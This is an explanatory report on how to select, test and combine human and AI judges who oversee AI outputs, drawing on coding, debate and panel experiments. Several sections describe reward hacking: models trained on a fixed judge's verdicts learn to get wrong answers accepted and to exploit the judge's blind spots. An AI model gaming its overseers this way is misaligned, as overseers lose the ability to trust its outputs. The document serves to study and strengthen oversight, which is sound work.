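A good test shows who judged one set of AI outputs well, but an overseer's job can differ from the test. Overseers may have to judge subjects the test did not cover. Errors may be rare at work, even though half the test items contained one. Developers may also train the AI on the overseers' verdicts, which teaches it to make the errors those overseers miss.

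In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and "expertise-limited verification". They want research on how to keep human judgments reliable as AI systems produce more work to check and become too capable for people to assess unaided.

### New subjects

Irving and Askell thought the ability to weigh an argument might carry over between fields, but the evidence so far suggests that only a small part of judging skill is general. In Hubeny and colleagues' experiments, scores on a reflection test correlated about 0.3 with skill at spotting false claims about politics, and about 0.3 with skill at spotting them about vaccines. If these two skills shared only reflection, they would correlate only about 0.1 with each other (0.30 × 0.32).

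Knowledge of the field seems to matter more. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Some programs had a silent defect, an error that the built-in checks did not catch. People who rated themselves advanced in Python found and fixed 57% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough.

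A direct test of transfer would score the same people on spotting errors in several fields. The *Confirmation bias* experiment covered several fields, but each person answered too few questions to show whether the same people did well in each. Until someone runs a study with long enough tests, employers should retest overseers who move to a new subject.

### Rare errors amid sound work

A judge's verdicts can change when errors become rare, even if the judge's sensitivity stays the same. Ada and Ben, the invented judges from earlier, both scored 80% on a test in which half of the outputs were flawed. If only one output in a hundred is flawed at work, and both try to be right as often as possible, they should flag an output only on very strong evidence. Ada would then catch about 3% of the flawed outputs, and Ben, whose sensitivity is higher, would catch about 22%.

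An employer could tell them both that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which would in theory bring them back to a neutral criterion. Ada would again catch 80% of the flawed outputs, but she would also flag 20% of the sound ones. In 1,000 outputs, she would catch eight real errors and raise 198 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that judges stay alert, which UK AISI expects to be difficult when nearly everything they see is fine.

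Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment tests the problem on a small scale. Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's program was correct, in two it had a silent defect, and in two it had an error that the built-in checks reported. The instructions warned that a program could pass the checks and still be incorrect. One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

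Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one that failed | 5 |
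| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In about two-thirds of the failures, people never tested any specific requirement. They may not have known enough to think of a useful test, or they may not have seen a reason to try.

A visible failure might supply that reason. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an error the checks had reported. When one correct program came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful, but they call the evidence suggestive because the 1-of-11 result comes from only six people.

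Another reason for doubt is that people fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure's effect had simply worn off, the six people should have returned to about that rate, not fallen to 9%. The correct program may have made them too trusting, or they may have been unlucky or less skilled.

### Is attention a trait or a state?

An employer can select attentive people if some are always more attentive than others, but if attention depends mostly on the moment, it is better to change how people work. Dissanayake and colleagues' data weakly suggest that attention depends mostly on the moment. Their totals imply that, of the 35 people with two recorded results, six fixed both silent defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If all 35 had been equally good, chance would have produced almost the same pattern (about six, 17 and 13).

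Two tasks per person are too few to rule out lasting differences between people, especially as the share of defects fixed ranged from 75% in the easiest task to 8% in the hardest. The link with Python skill also suggests some lasting differences exist. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other said they had checked more thoroughly on the task they got right, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Across all participants, successful tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8, though some of the extra time probably went on repairing the program.

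Between the two rounds, participants saw whether their first three programs had worked. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. Practice may explain part of this gain, but it is consistent with feedback making people check better. Planting known errors in ordinary work, as airports do, could help overseers stay alert as well as measure their skill. A selection test could include a long run of mostly sound outputs, with a few errors near the end, to see whose performance holds up.

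### Human judges in debate experiments

Several experiments have compared debate with consultancy, but they set out to compare methods, not judges.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could read a science-fiction story and quote short passages from it, while the judge saw only the arguments and quotations. A leaderboard ranked judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

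In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used similar stories but had AI models do the arguing. They hired 21 judges through a recruiting firm. When GPT-4 Turbo argued, debate again beat consultancy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges' prior beliefs. The researchers screened 650 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Those chosen judged factual claims about the disease after talking to one or two AI advisers.

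Carro and colleagues also recruited through Prolific. They required English as a first language and a 95% approval rate, but did not test judging skill. Their 507 participants considered little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a false belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 84% |
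| Khan and colleagues | 76% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% | 57.6% |

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the consultancy group started at 51.3% and did not improve. The debate result comes from about 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing. Scores were much higher in the two story experiments, but there the debaters' only advantage was having read a text the judge had not. Quotations from the text could close much of that gap, but an AI that reasons better than its judge may be harder to check.

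Rahman and colleagues found that the two belief groups did about equally well after debate (71% and 69%). They differed more after consultancy. Mainstream judges kept a correct first answer only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued against it, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Holding the accepted view therefore did not protect people from a persuasive AI. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points.

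None of these experiments established whether some judges are consistently better than others. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged one exchange. Rahman and colleagues' participants each judged about nine debates, which would give their scores a reliability of only about 0.2 if judges' true accuracy had a spread of 8 points.

Michael and colleagues' leaderboard came closer. Two members of the research team judged a combined 36 of the human debates without a mistake. If every judge were right 84% of the time, a given pair would do this about once in 500 attempts. But if 19 such judges had each judged 18 debates, at least two would have had perfect records about one time in five. The two also did worse in the other formats.

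The errors in that experiment suggest a more specific quality to look for, which is patience. In a third of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. An employer could measure how often candidates stop this early, and could also prevent it by requiring another round.

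### An AI trained on the judge's verdicts

An ordinary test contains errors that somebody chose in advance. But training an AI on a judge's verdicts favours the errors that the judge misses, even if neither the AI nor the developer knows the judge's weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that AI systems may make mistakes unlike people's, so experience of checking human work may not help reviewers find them.

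Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this process with AI judges. Small language models were trained on school mathematics problems, with rewards based on a fixed judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. The judge never saw the right answer. The table shows the results for the smallest model, which solved 33% of a separate set of problems before this training. At its threshold, each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

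| Judge | Area under the curve before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted later | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Judges that were more accurate before training tended to be fooled less by it. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judge's initial area under the curve had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how badly training fooled it. But even the best judge's initial error rate was a poor guide to how it performed later. It accepted one answer that added 5, 8 and 28 correctly until the last step, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Two judges with nearly the same initial score ended up accepting 86% and 76% of wrong answers.

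Wang repeated the training with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The larger model then improved by about 5 points, so its earlier lack of progress was at least partly due to the judge. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with correct rewards. The experiment used small models and AI judges. Human judges may notice when they keep seeing the same trick, but in RLHF a fixed reward model often stands in for the annotators and cannot detect the repetition.

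Selecting judges by a single test could make the problem worse. Suppose every candidate can spot two of three kinds of error (wrong calculations, misused citations and gaps in logic) but always misses the third. If the test contains only wrong calculations and misused citations, in equal numbers, the candidates with perfect scores will be those who miss gaps in logic. A panel of three such candidates would approve every gap in logic, and training the AI on their verdicts would steer it towards such gaps. A panel with one candidate of each kind would catch every error by two votes to one, even though two of its members missed half of the errors on the test.

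Real candidates are not so neatly divided, and people who are good at finding one kind of error may also be better at finding others. But a test provides no direct evidence about the kinds of error it leaves out, so it should cover many kinds, and the examiner should add new ones that people discover during training.

Geoffrey Irving, now at UK AISI, has proposed a way for debate to tolerate wrong human answers on a small, unknown share of questions. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers, but only on that share of the possible questions. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on any small set of human answers being right.

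A judge who scores 99% on ordinary questions could still be wrong about every question that decides a debate, because skilled debaters could steer each debate towards the other 1%. Irving points out that the questions trained debaters raise may be very different from natural ones. Examiners should therefore take some test questions from debates between trained AI systems. They would need slower, better-equipped teams to establish the answers, and even those teams might share the judges' mistakes.

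Debate may reduce the damage during training, because the opponent gains by exposing attempts to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini model trained on mathematics with a fixed, weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model quickly learned to fool the judge. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. But the critic could also learn to fool the judge, so the researchers had to limit what the two sides could do.

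### Panels and shared errors

An employer can also protect against one person's weaknesses by using several judges. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote is more accurate than a single vote if the voters make their mistakes independently and each is right more than half of the time. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right 65% of the time, and among seven it is right 71% of the time.

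When judges are right less than half the time, the effect reverses, and adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right just 29% of the time. Training could teach the AI to disguise some errors so well that judges miss them more than half the time, and a larger panel would then approve more of them.

Judges who share mistakes also add less to a panel. When people's ratings have errors of equal size that correlate *r* with one another, the average of *n* ratings is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

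effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 3.3.

AI judges seem to share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where a judging model called Jev was confidently wrong, although some of the answer key's labels may have been mistaken. The paper also reports that no panel reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

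Human panels did somewhat better in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which grouped people's verdicts after the debates and gave more weight to confident judges. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Most of that increase came from the debates, because individuals in the same pool were right about 61% of the time afterwards. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 66% of the time, which is close to the panels' result.

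The benefit of weighting by confidence is less certain. An unweighted vote reached 62.5%, and the percentages imply a difference of only two groups out of 72. People who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, which gives some reason to weight by confidence. But Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. An employer should check that more confident judges are also more accurate at the job in question before giving their votes more weight.

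Discussion did not help Carro and colleagues' human panels, which were 63% accurate before it and 62% after. In panels of copies of one AI model, discussion that required agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and in these uniform panels they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

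### Selection, diversity and better tools

Diversity among judges can make up for several percentage points of individual accuracy. If three top scorers are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 80% of the time. Three judges who make mistakes independently would match them if each were right only 71% of the time. This is the extreme case, and the advantage shrinks if the top scorers make some different mistakes, as the members of the select crowds described earlier did.

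The two aims conflict less if an employer uses the test to set a minimum standard and then picks a varied group from those who pass. Judges who have different training and use different methods of checking are more likely to make different mistakes. The employer can measure this by comparing which errors in the test each person misses. Two people with the same score make a better pair if they miss different errors than if they miss the same ones.

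Keeping a few judges out of training also makes sense. If the training judges start to accept more of the AI's answers but the separate judges don't, the AI has probably learned to exploit the training judges. The separate judges should not all have passed the same test, or they may share the training judges' weakness.

The evidence for giving judges better tools is stronger than the evidence for selecting more skilled judges. In the four experiments with human judges, people who saw a debate were about 9 to 12 points more accurate than those who heard from a consultant. Hiring the top 5% of scorers on a 20-question test would raise accuracy by about 10 points if skill varied as much as the earlier example assumed, but nobody has measured how much it varies among debate judges. Tools don't always make people more accurate, though, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their redesigned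 display.

The failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggest that a tool listing which requirements nobody has tested yet would be more useful. It might have helped in the 29 cases where people ran only general checks or none of their own. It would have helped less for the five people who had evidence of the defect but misread it, because skill or training matters more in their case.

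*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says that selecting and training judges, clearer review interfaces and structured discussion are "likely to be insufficient" for research that people judge badly in systematic ways. It describes methods that break a hard question into easier ones as more promising. But some of the smaller questions, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another, would still need judgment, and experts may disagree about the answers.
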